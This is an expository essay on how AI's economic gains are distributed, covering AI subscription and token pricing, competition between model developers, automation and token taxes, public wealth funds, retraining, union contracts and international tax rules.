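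The price of a plan doesn't fully determine how much work customers can do with it, and they can get less done for the same money when computing power is scarce. OpenAI stopped selling its $200 plan to new customers on 10 September because of demand for its GPT-6 Astra model. It brought the plan back three weeks later with about half the previous allowance (Keverenge, 2026, *ChatGPT's $200 Pro plan is finally coming back*). OpenAI argued that cheaper models and the end of a five-hour cap would make up for this. After the company corrected a billing mistake in November, paying customers could reach their GPT-6.2 limits up to 40% sooner (Barlow, 2026, *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over*).

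The price range is even wider for software firms that pay by the token. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found prices from $0.01 to $150 per million input tokens, a 15,000-fold difference. OpenAI also tells its business customers that a model uses more tokens when it reasons for longer, so the same question can cost more even at the same price per token.

### Cheaper plans in India

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go in India in August 2025, five months before it reached the United States. The plan costs ₹399 a month in India, between $4 and $5. Even with the large discount from the US price, someone earning ₹20,000 a month would spend 2% of their income on it, ten times the share for an American earning $4,000 a month.

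Companies have also given Indians free subscriptions. OpenAI offered a free year of ChatGPT Go from 4 November 2025, which renews at ₹399 a month unless the user cancels (Business Today, *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro*, 2026). The phone companies Jio and Airtel gave customers subscriptions to Gemini and to the AI search service Perplexity. Some customers who tried to cancel Go in August 2026 could keep it for ₹99 a month for three months (Kanchwala, *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99*, 2026). The offer could appear after a customer complained about the price and named Gemini as the alternative, so competition evidently lowers what Indians pay.

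The first free years have only just ended, and it isn't clear how many people will pay. Advertising may cover part of the cost for the rest. OpenAI announced in August that it would show adverts in India to adults on the Free and Go plans, according to Prokerala's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers*. That keeps a basic chatbot available to people who can't pay for one. But Go mostly adds more use of the basic model, and the mid-2026 version of OpenAI's *Pricing* page listed advanced reasoning under Plus and above. OpenAI mentions local prices only for Go, so poorer customers get a discount on the chatbot but not on the tools closest to agents.

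### Two prices moving in opposite directions

The lowest price of an AI answer of a given quality has fallen sharply. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises research by Epoch AI on five benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI in mathematics, science and games such as chess. For each score, the researchers tracked the cost of using the cheapest model that could reach it, which fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model cost about $0.30 a question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for $0.0004 a question. The cost of reaching a score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to about 4.7-fold a year two years later.

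Prices that customers face have fallen much less. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, matched 21,024 published prices to benchmark scores to estimate how much models of equal ability cost at different dates. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the quality-adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year, with a wide margin of error, and didn't fall at all in the last six months of that period. The whole decline came from new models that were better at similar prices, and the average listed price rose slightly. Zhu found no clear decline in the cost of completing a task, but the data are too sparse to rule one out.

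Epoch AI follows the single cheapest model at each level, which few customers may use, while Zhu's index covers the whole market. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) weights models by how much people use them and finds that the price of the same quality of answer fell by 71% a year. It also finds that the average price buyers paid per token fell by only 17% a year. If both figures are right, buyers are spending most of the saving on better models.

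How soon poorer users can afford today's best AI tools depends heavily on which estimate is right. At Epoch AI's rate, $20 a month will buy in a year what costs $260 today. At Zhu's rate, it will buy what costs $33. With that budget, a small firm in Nairobi or a self-employed translator in Ohio could use today's best tools within about a year at Epoch AI's rate, if they have the skills and connection. At Zhu's rate, they would wait several years.

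Meanwhile, heavy users spend more and more. OpenAI's researchers have roughly doubled their use of coding agents every month, measured at the prices customers pay, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. An agent may read thousands of files, try several approaches and check its work, so it uses far more tokens than a chat. A firm that can afford that many tokens can run many agents at once, while a firm on a $20 plan soon reaches its limit.

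### Whether a better model widens the gap

Barr suggests that workers with the most advanced and expensive models might do better than those with basic ones. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by giving some workers a leading model and others a basic one, then tracking their pay. The existing evidence covers who uses AI and how much.

The earlier example of a job with two tasks, based on Benzell and Myers's model, shows how large the effect could be. The table gives each worker's output. In the last row, the strong worker gets the better tool and the weak worker keeps the basic one.

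| | Weak worker | Strong worker | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 9 | 2.25 |
| Both use the basic tool | 6 | 9 | 1.5 |
| Both use the better tool | 12 | 18 | 1.5 |
| Only the strong worker has the better tool | 6 | 18 | 3.0 |

When the workers have unequal tools, the ratio between them is larger than it was without AI, even though the weaker worker has also improved. Better-paid workers are more likely to have an employer who buys them the more expensive tool, so without any effort to spread access, many workplaces would look more like the last row.

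The advantage of having the newest model also depends on the work. Someone who needs help with a tax form or a letter to a landlord gets nearly all the benefit from a model that is a year old. The newest model matters more when people compete. If two law firms bid for the same client, the one with the better AI may win even if both have become excellent, and last year's model at a thirteenth of the price doesn't help the other. Falling prices therefore raise living standards more reliably than they narrow gaps in pay.

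### How competition divides the gain

When AI saves a customer money, the price the seller can charge determines how the two share the gain. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes a market that became fiercely competitive in little more than a year. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly ahead. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that outperformed the original GPT-4, and users preferred the top-ranked model to the second only about 55% of the time. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months. Korinek and Vipra compare this to Bertrand competition, in which rivals selling nearly the same product undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of serving one more customer.

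Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware, push prices down further. Suppose an AI model does a job worth $100 to a firm and costs $10 to run. A single seller could charge close to $100. If a free model also costs $10 to run but does the job less well, so that the result is worth $70, the firm can gain $60 by using it, and the seller of the better model can charge at most $40. If the free model's result were worth only $30, the seller could charge up to $80.

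The lag between free and paid models affects how much the owners of paid models can earn. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity skills in October 2026. Its *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reported that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind in 2025. Those findings cover particular tests, and the lag could be longer for work that takes an agent many hours.

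The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that open models threaten the leading firms as much as they appear to. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), he argues that those firms' newest models are better and are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance. He may be right that customers will stay, but they can benefit from a free alternative without switching, because the leading firms have to hold prices low enough to keep them.

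Korinek and Vipra expect competition among AI developers to weaken over time because of economies of scale. A model costs a lot to develop but little to serve to each additional customer. Suppose training costs $3 billion and the model is out of date after a year, while serving a customer costs $5 a month. A company with 50 million customers needs $10 a month from each to break even, and one with 5 million needs $55. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training leading models rises about 3.5-fold a year, which leaves fewer companies able to compete. Korinek and Vipra also worry about vertical integration, where a company that develops models also controls the computing power its rivals need or the products through which people use AI.

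If rivals drop out, the surviving companies could raise prices. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* reports that two heavily used models became more expensive after customers had adopted them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in July 2025 and DeepSeek's V4 Flash in August 2026. Both had started at promotional prices. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr says that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so part of the fall in prices comes from a subsidy, not lower costs.

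Expensive plans can help keep prices down for everyone else. If a company can recover its development costs from programmers who pay $500 a month, it can afford to offer a basic version for little or nothing. Requiring it to sell one version at one price might raise the price for the poorest users. But under tiered pricing, people who pay little also get a weaker tool.

Even if model developers competed fiercely, customers wouldn't get all the gains. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI. Much of the money AI developers get from customers and investors therefore goes to companies that make chips and run data centres, and those companies can keep charging high prices as long as computing power is scarce. Even a free model needs hardware that someone has to pay for.

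## How far can public policy and bargaining change the outcome?

Competition can push AI companies to pass savings on to customers, but Barr doesn't expect competition alone to reduce inequality, because labour and capital markets also determine who gains. Governments can tax the winners, give everyone a stake in AI companies or retrain people who lose work, and unions can bargain over how employers use AI. Most of the evidence on these measures predates generative AI and comes from other shocks, such as oil booms, factory closures and cheap imports.

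### Taxes on labour, machines and AI

Taxes on labour can lead an employer to choose a machine even when a worker would do the task for less. Suppose a worker would do a task for $75 and a machine can do it for $90. If taxes take a quarter of what the employer spends on labour, the worker costs $100, so the employer buys the machine. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that US taxes took 25.5% to 33.5% of income from labour. The rate on equipment and software fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s and 5% after a 2017 reform.

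That gap is unlikely to have closed since. A 2025 law again lets firms deduct the whole cost of equipment in the year they buy it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025). Suppose a profitable firm pays $100 for a machine that brings in $110 a year later. At the 21% corporate tax rate, the deduction saves the firm $21, so the machine costs it $79, and it keeps $86.90 of the $110 after tax. That is a 10% return, the same as without any tax. The Congressional Research Service's *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* (2025) puts the remaining tax, including what investors pay, at 3.3% for corporate equipment and 1.8% for software, and estimates a 47% subsidy for research and development. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Acemoglu and colleagues, who used a different method.

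Acemoglu and colleagues calculated that the best tax rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital. Adopting them would raise employment by 4% and the labour share by 0.8 percentage points. If other taxes stayed the same, a 10% tax on automation would raise employment by 1.1% and the labour share by 1.9 points. It would stop only automation that cuts costs by less than 10%, which displaces workers without adding much output. By their measure, the labour share fell by seven points between 1980 and 2017, so the automation tax would recover about a quarter of the loss.

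The Tax Foundation objects that this reasoning ignores the productive work people can do once a machine replaces them. The objection is stronger if displaced workers find other jobs quickly. Governments would also have to decide what counts as AI, and Faivre and Cen (2026) warn in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that it is hard to separate AI from the software around it. They also warn that companies could move their computing to places with lower taxes. South Korea, which reduced a tax credit for automation in 2017, offers one of the few real tests. Faivre and Cen cite an evaluation suggesting that the change may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs.

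A government that wants to share AI's gains needs a different tax from one that wants to slow automation. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) presents a model in which a proportional tax on profits doesn't affect how much firms automate. If automating a task adds $100 to profit, a 30% tax still leaves the firm $70 better off, but a $120 levy on automating the task would make automation unprofitable. A profit tax therefore suits a government that wants revenue without discouraging automation.

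Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, model how much a government could raise by taxing wages if wages became a small part of income. The maximum, as a share of output, is s ÷ (1 + εs), where s is labour's share of income and ε measures how strongly people's working hours respond to their pay after tax. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 50% of output when workers receive two-thirds of income, 29% when they receive one-third, and less than 10% when they receive a tenth. All US taxes together now raise about 25% of output.

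They would therefore rely more on taxing consumption and return part of the revenue in equal payments. Suppose one person spends $20,000 a year and another spends $100,000. A 20% tax on spending collects $4,000 from the first and $20,000 from the second. If the government returns all of this revenue, giving each person $12,000, the first gains $8,000 and the second loses $8,000. Unlike a tax on the return to investment, a tax on spending at a constant rate doesn't discourage people from building more machines. But the very rich spend little of their income, so their fortunes can grow for decades before they are taxed.

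Korinek and Lockwood disagree with Acemoglu and colleagues about capital taxes. Korinek and Lockwood would tax monopoly profits heavily but leave the ordinary return on investment alone, partly because their model assumes everyone can work as much as they want at the going wage. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that problems in the labour market already keep employment too low, so they see more benefit in lighter taxes on labour. The case for taxing machines is therefore stronger if AI leaves people without work than if it mainly shifts them to other jobs.

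Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax, a surcharge that sellers would collect on the use of AI models. Korinek and Lockwood would apply it only to consumers, because taxing firms for using AI would discourage production. A tax per token, rather than on the price, would cost more in languages that software splits into more tokens, such as Gujarati.

Workers may need help before AI companies earn enough to pay for it. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, a tax on a dominant AI company's profits can't at first cover the losses of the workers AI replaces, so the government must also tax workers whose pay AI raises. The tax rate depends on what the government promises. Suppose the replaced workers earn 20 out of a total income of 100. AI first cuts their income to 15 and raises everyone else's from 80 to 90, then later cuts theirs to 10 and raises everyone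 else's to 200.

| Promise to displaced workers | Tax on everyone else, early | Tax on everyone else, later |
|---|---|---|
| Their old income of 20 | 5.6% | 5% |
| Their old share of 20% | 6.7% | 16% |

Keeping people from becoming poorer gets easier as the economy grows, but keeping inequality from widening gets harder.

### Owning a share of the gains

A government can own part of companies instead of taxing their profits each year. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) argue that if AI could do all essential work, income would go mainly to whoever owned the computing hardware and robots. They think public ownership, or a basic income financed by taxing capital, would then do the most to limit inequality. Their argument is theoretical, but two existing funds show how public ownership works.

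Alaska built its Permanent Fund from oil revenue and has paid nearly every resident an equal annual dividend since 1982. The dividend was $1,000 per person in 2025. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) found that the dividend had no effect on overall employment but raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points.

An annual payment of $1,000 per person would noticeably reduce inequality across the United States. Assuming two people per household, it would raise household income at the 10th percentile from about $20,000 to $22,000 and at the 90th from $261,300 to $263,300, so the 90-10 ratio would fall from 13.1 to 12.0. But paying every American would cost about $340 billion a year. Alaska limits annual withdrawals to 5% of its fund, and under that rule a national fund would need nearly $7 trillion, about an eighth of what the richest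 1% own.

Norway's fund is much larger, at about $2 trillion for 5.6 million people. It pays for public services instead of individual dividends, and the government aims to spend about 3% of it a year. The fund invests only abroad and owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, including stakes in Nvidia and Microsoft. Norway therefore earns income from AI without having a leading AI company.

Both funds started with publicly owned oil, whereas private investors already own the AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill that would make large AI companies pay a one-time tax in stock to start a public fund, according to Faivre and Cen. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed an American Equity Fund that would distribute gains from owning AI capital. Korinek and Lockwood note that an unexpected one-time tax on existing wealth wouldn't discourage investment that has already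 happened, but investors might fear another one. A fund that buys shares at market prices avoids this problem, but those prices already reflect the profits investors expect, so the fund earns unusually high returns only if profits exceed those expectations.

Public investment funds offer workers insurance against losing their jobs to AI. If AI develops slowly, a fund's returns are modest, but if AI displaces many workers, the fund probably grows when they need it most. Politicians can still change who benefits. Since 2016, Alaska's Permanent Fund has paid smaller dividends than the traditional formula would give, because politicians have used some of the money to help cover the state budget.

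### What retraining achieved

Retraining has worked much better in some American programmes than in others. In a national experiment with the main federal programme for job seekers, reported in 2017, career counselling raised earnings over 30 months, but access to funding for training didn't. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments with programmes that prepare people for particular industries, such as health care or information technology. In the year after training, participants earned 14% to 39% more than applicants who hadn't got a place, mostly because they had moved into better-paid jobs.

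Those programmes screened applicants for basic skills and motivation, so the results may not hold for everyone who loses a job. They also worked closely with employers, which is hard to do for millions of people at once.

Evidence on workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition is closer to the case of AI. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) compares workers whose applications for government help went to investigators with different approval rates. Workers whose applications were approved earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years, but the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of that period.

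AI could make the gain from retraining disappear sooner. Suppose training costs a worker $10,000 in lost pay and then raises earnings by $6,000 a year. The worker ends up $50,000 ahead if the skill lasts ten years but only $8,000 ahead if it lasts three. According to Barhoumi and colleagues, participants in an IMF workshop considered retraining less reliable when the jobs people train for are also shrinking. They also saw a role for wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone takes a worse-paid job. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) found in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* that American workers over 50 who were eligible for wage insurance returned to work sooner and earned more in the long run.

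Most of these programmes help people who have lost a job. But the clearest sign of AI in the employment data so far is that firms are hiring fewer young people in exposed occupations. People who were never hired can't apply for help as displaced workers, so apprenticeships or subsidies for junior jobs would fit this problem better.

### What unions have won

The Writers Guild of America, the union of American film and television writers, won rules on AI after a 148-day strike in 2023. Studios can't require writers to use AI and must tell them when they are given AI-generated material. Studios also can't treat an AI draft as source material, which would let them pay a writer the lower fee for adapting it. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees.

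The agreement protected pay and credit for each job but not the number of jobs. Television writing jobs fell by about 40% in the 2023–24 season, according to the union, as studios made fewer series and the strike stopped production. Those losses had little to do with AI, but they show that a rule about how an employer uses technology doesn't make the employer hire.

American dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts negotiated over jobs as well as pay. Their six-year contract, which members approved in February 2025, raises pay by 62% and bars ports from introducing fully automated equipment. Ports may add some semi-automated cranes if they also hire workers. Dockworkers have also bargained for a share of the gains from technology. Since the 1960s, employers have paid royalties on shipping containers, which removed much of the work of loading cargo by hand.

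Few workers have as much leverage as dockworkers. A port strike quickly disrupts trade, and companies can't move the ports abroad, whereas a bank can move its call centre or replace some of its calls with software. Only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union. Restrictions on automation can also raise costs for customers, and they protect people who already have jobs. Similar restrictions in other occupations might widen the gap between age groups that has already appeared in jobs exposed to AI.

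### Shared computing and public models

Governments can also make AI cheaper to build and adapt. India's government lets start-ups and researchers rent time on more than 38,000 AI chips for about ₹65 an hour, less than a dollar. In 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model trained on text in more than 1,000 languages. Barhoumi and colleagues suggest that governments may need to provide shared infrastructure or public models for small firms that can't afford their own.

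These projects mostly help people who already know how to build software. Even with cheap chips, a shopkeeper still has to learn to use AI, and the firms in the World Bank's survey that didn't use it mostly cited cost or lack of knowledge. India's whole pool of chips is also much smaller than the largest private data centres, so it is better suited to supporting local products than to developing models that match the leading ones.

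More competition among AI sellers doesn't necessarily narrow pay gaps. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* models a monopolist that charges more for AI than competing sellers would, so firms adopt it more slowly and the wage gap between workers whom AI replaces and those it helps widens less. The economy also produces less, which leaves less to redistribute. In this model, cheaper AI reduces inequality only if taxes redistribute part of the extra income.

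### Profits that arise in another country

A government can redistribute AI's gains only if it can tax them. Suppose a country produces 100, of which workers receive 50 and the owners of machines and AI receive the other 50. If residents own all the machines and AI, a 30% tax on the owners' income raises 15. If foreigners own four-fifths and the government can't tax the income that leaves the country, the same tax raises 3. Growiec and colleagues, whose model includes foreign ownership, point out that losing this income to foreigners affects people in the country the same way as losing it to AI systems that keep it for themselves.

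Countries usually tax a foreign company's profits only if it has an office or another fixed base there, and an AI company can serve customers in Nairobi without one. Some governments have therefore taxed digital companies' local revenue instead. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), which uses illustrative rates, taxes on robots and corporate profits capture little of the income from AI, while a levy collected at source captures the value AI creates locally.

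But sellers can pass such a tax on to their customers. When Britain introduced a 2% tax on digital services in 2020, Google added a 2% fee to the bills of its advertisers there. If an AI company does the same in Kenya, Kenyan customers pay the tax, so it redistributes money within the country without bringing in any from abroad. The same applies to sales taxes on AI subscriptions.

Small countries also risk retaliation. Canada abandoned its digital services tax in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks. More than 130 countries and territories agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinational companies, but in January 2026 they agreed to exempt companies based in the United States from its main cross-border rules. Negotiators at the United Nations aim to finish a tax convention in 2027 that would include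 rules on services sold across borders. The United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, left those talks in 2025.

Barhoumi and colleagues expect corporate taxes to replace only part of the lost tax revenue from wages, with the worst shortfalls in countries that mainly buy AI services from abroad. UNDP warns that countries such as Viet Nam and the Philippines could lose jobs without the budget to cushion the loss, while richer countries can pay for retraining. A low-income country with an average income of about $62 a month would have about $110 per person a year for all public services if it collected 15% of income in taxes. It would have too little to invest to copy Norway's fund.

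Some proposals would share income directly between countries. O'Keefe and colleagues (2020) proposed a windfall clause, under which AI companies promise to give away part of their profits if these exceed a set share of world output. If that share were 1%, a company would owe nothing until it made more than $1 trillion a year in profit. The pledge costs companies little today, which makes them more likely to sign, but it wouldn't help poor countries over the next few years. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a global fund to help developing countries build skills and computing capacity. Its target is $3 billion, while five American technology companies plan to invest more than 250 times that amount this year.

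### How much difference policy has made

The best guide to how much national policy can change inequality is a comparison of rich countries during the spread of computers. According to the *World Inequality Report 2018*, the top 1% received about 10% of income in both Western Europe and the United States in 1980. By 2016 their share was 12% in Western Europe and 20% in the United States. Europe adopted computers too, so the technology didn't make the American outcome inevitable.

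Europe is more equal than the United States mainly because people's incomes are closer together before taxes and benefits, according to *Why Is Europe More Equal than the United States?* (Blanchet, Chancel and Gethin, 2022). The United States redistributes a larger share of national income to poorer people than any European country does, after counting indirect taxes and public services such as health care. Minimum wages, collective bargaining and access to education can all contribute to smaller income gaps before taxes and benefits, though the study doesn't measure the effect of each. Part of the difference between Europe and the United States may also have nothing to do with policy, since the United States has more of the very large technology and financial firms.

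Europe's use of minimum wages and union contracts is encouraging for countries whose workers still earn most of the national income. But these policies can't do much for people whose work has lost most of its value, so they would be less effective if machines did nearly everything. Taxes on capital and public ownership would then have to do more, and no country has tried those on the scale that Growiec and colleagues have in mind.

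Policy makes less difference to inequality between countries. In the IMF's model, low-income countries that became as well prepared for AI as the best in their group would close only about a quarter of the gap between their gain from AI and that of the United States. Few are likely to manage even that within ten years. Good policy might achieve more through AI tools that the model leaves out, such as weather forecasts for farmers.

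### Whether anyone can steer the technology

In July 2026, economists including 16 Nobel laureates published an appeal called *We Must Act Now*. More than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed it at its release (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026), and close to 1,800 people had endorsed it when Forbes (2026) reported on it. It argues that AI may become much more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the industrial revolution did, in far less time. It calls on economists, governments and technology leaders to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI towards complementing people.

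Lichtenberg (2026) notes that the appeal doesn't claim to have answers, and its signatories have different priorities. Daron Acemoglu wants to redirect the technology itself, while Ajay Agrawal, one of the organisers, emphasises redesigning political and economic systems. Both believe the distribution of AI's gains is not yet settled.

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil argue in *The future of AI is already written* (2025) that governments could delay full automation but not prevent it. The three founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. They say inventions appear once the knowledge they need exists, which is why separate inventors often arrive at the same thing at about the same time. In their view, a company or country that used AI only as an assistant would lose to rivals that automated the whole job.

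This argument is strongest for products that companies sell across borders. If an American bank kept human call-centre staff and a British rival didn't, the American bank would have higher costs. The argument is weaker for hospitals, schools and public offices, where governments pay for much of the work and can decide which tools to buy. Rules that apply to all competitors in a country also reduce the competitive pressure, as the dockworkers' contract does for ports on the same coast.

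Competition also affects which technologies survive more than it affects who receives the income from them. Even if every country ended up with the same AI, countries could tax and own it differently, much as France and the United States used the same computers but had different wage gaps. The founders of Mechanize may be right about full automation, but that would not determine how equal the result would be.

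Time could be a tighter constraint. Korinek and Lockwood note that steering AI towards helping workers stops being effective once labour has lost most of its value, so that option may be available only for a limited time. Public ownership also takes years to build. Norway's parliament created its oil fund in 1990, two decades after the country's first big oil discovery, and the fund received its first deposit in 1996.
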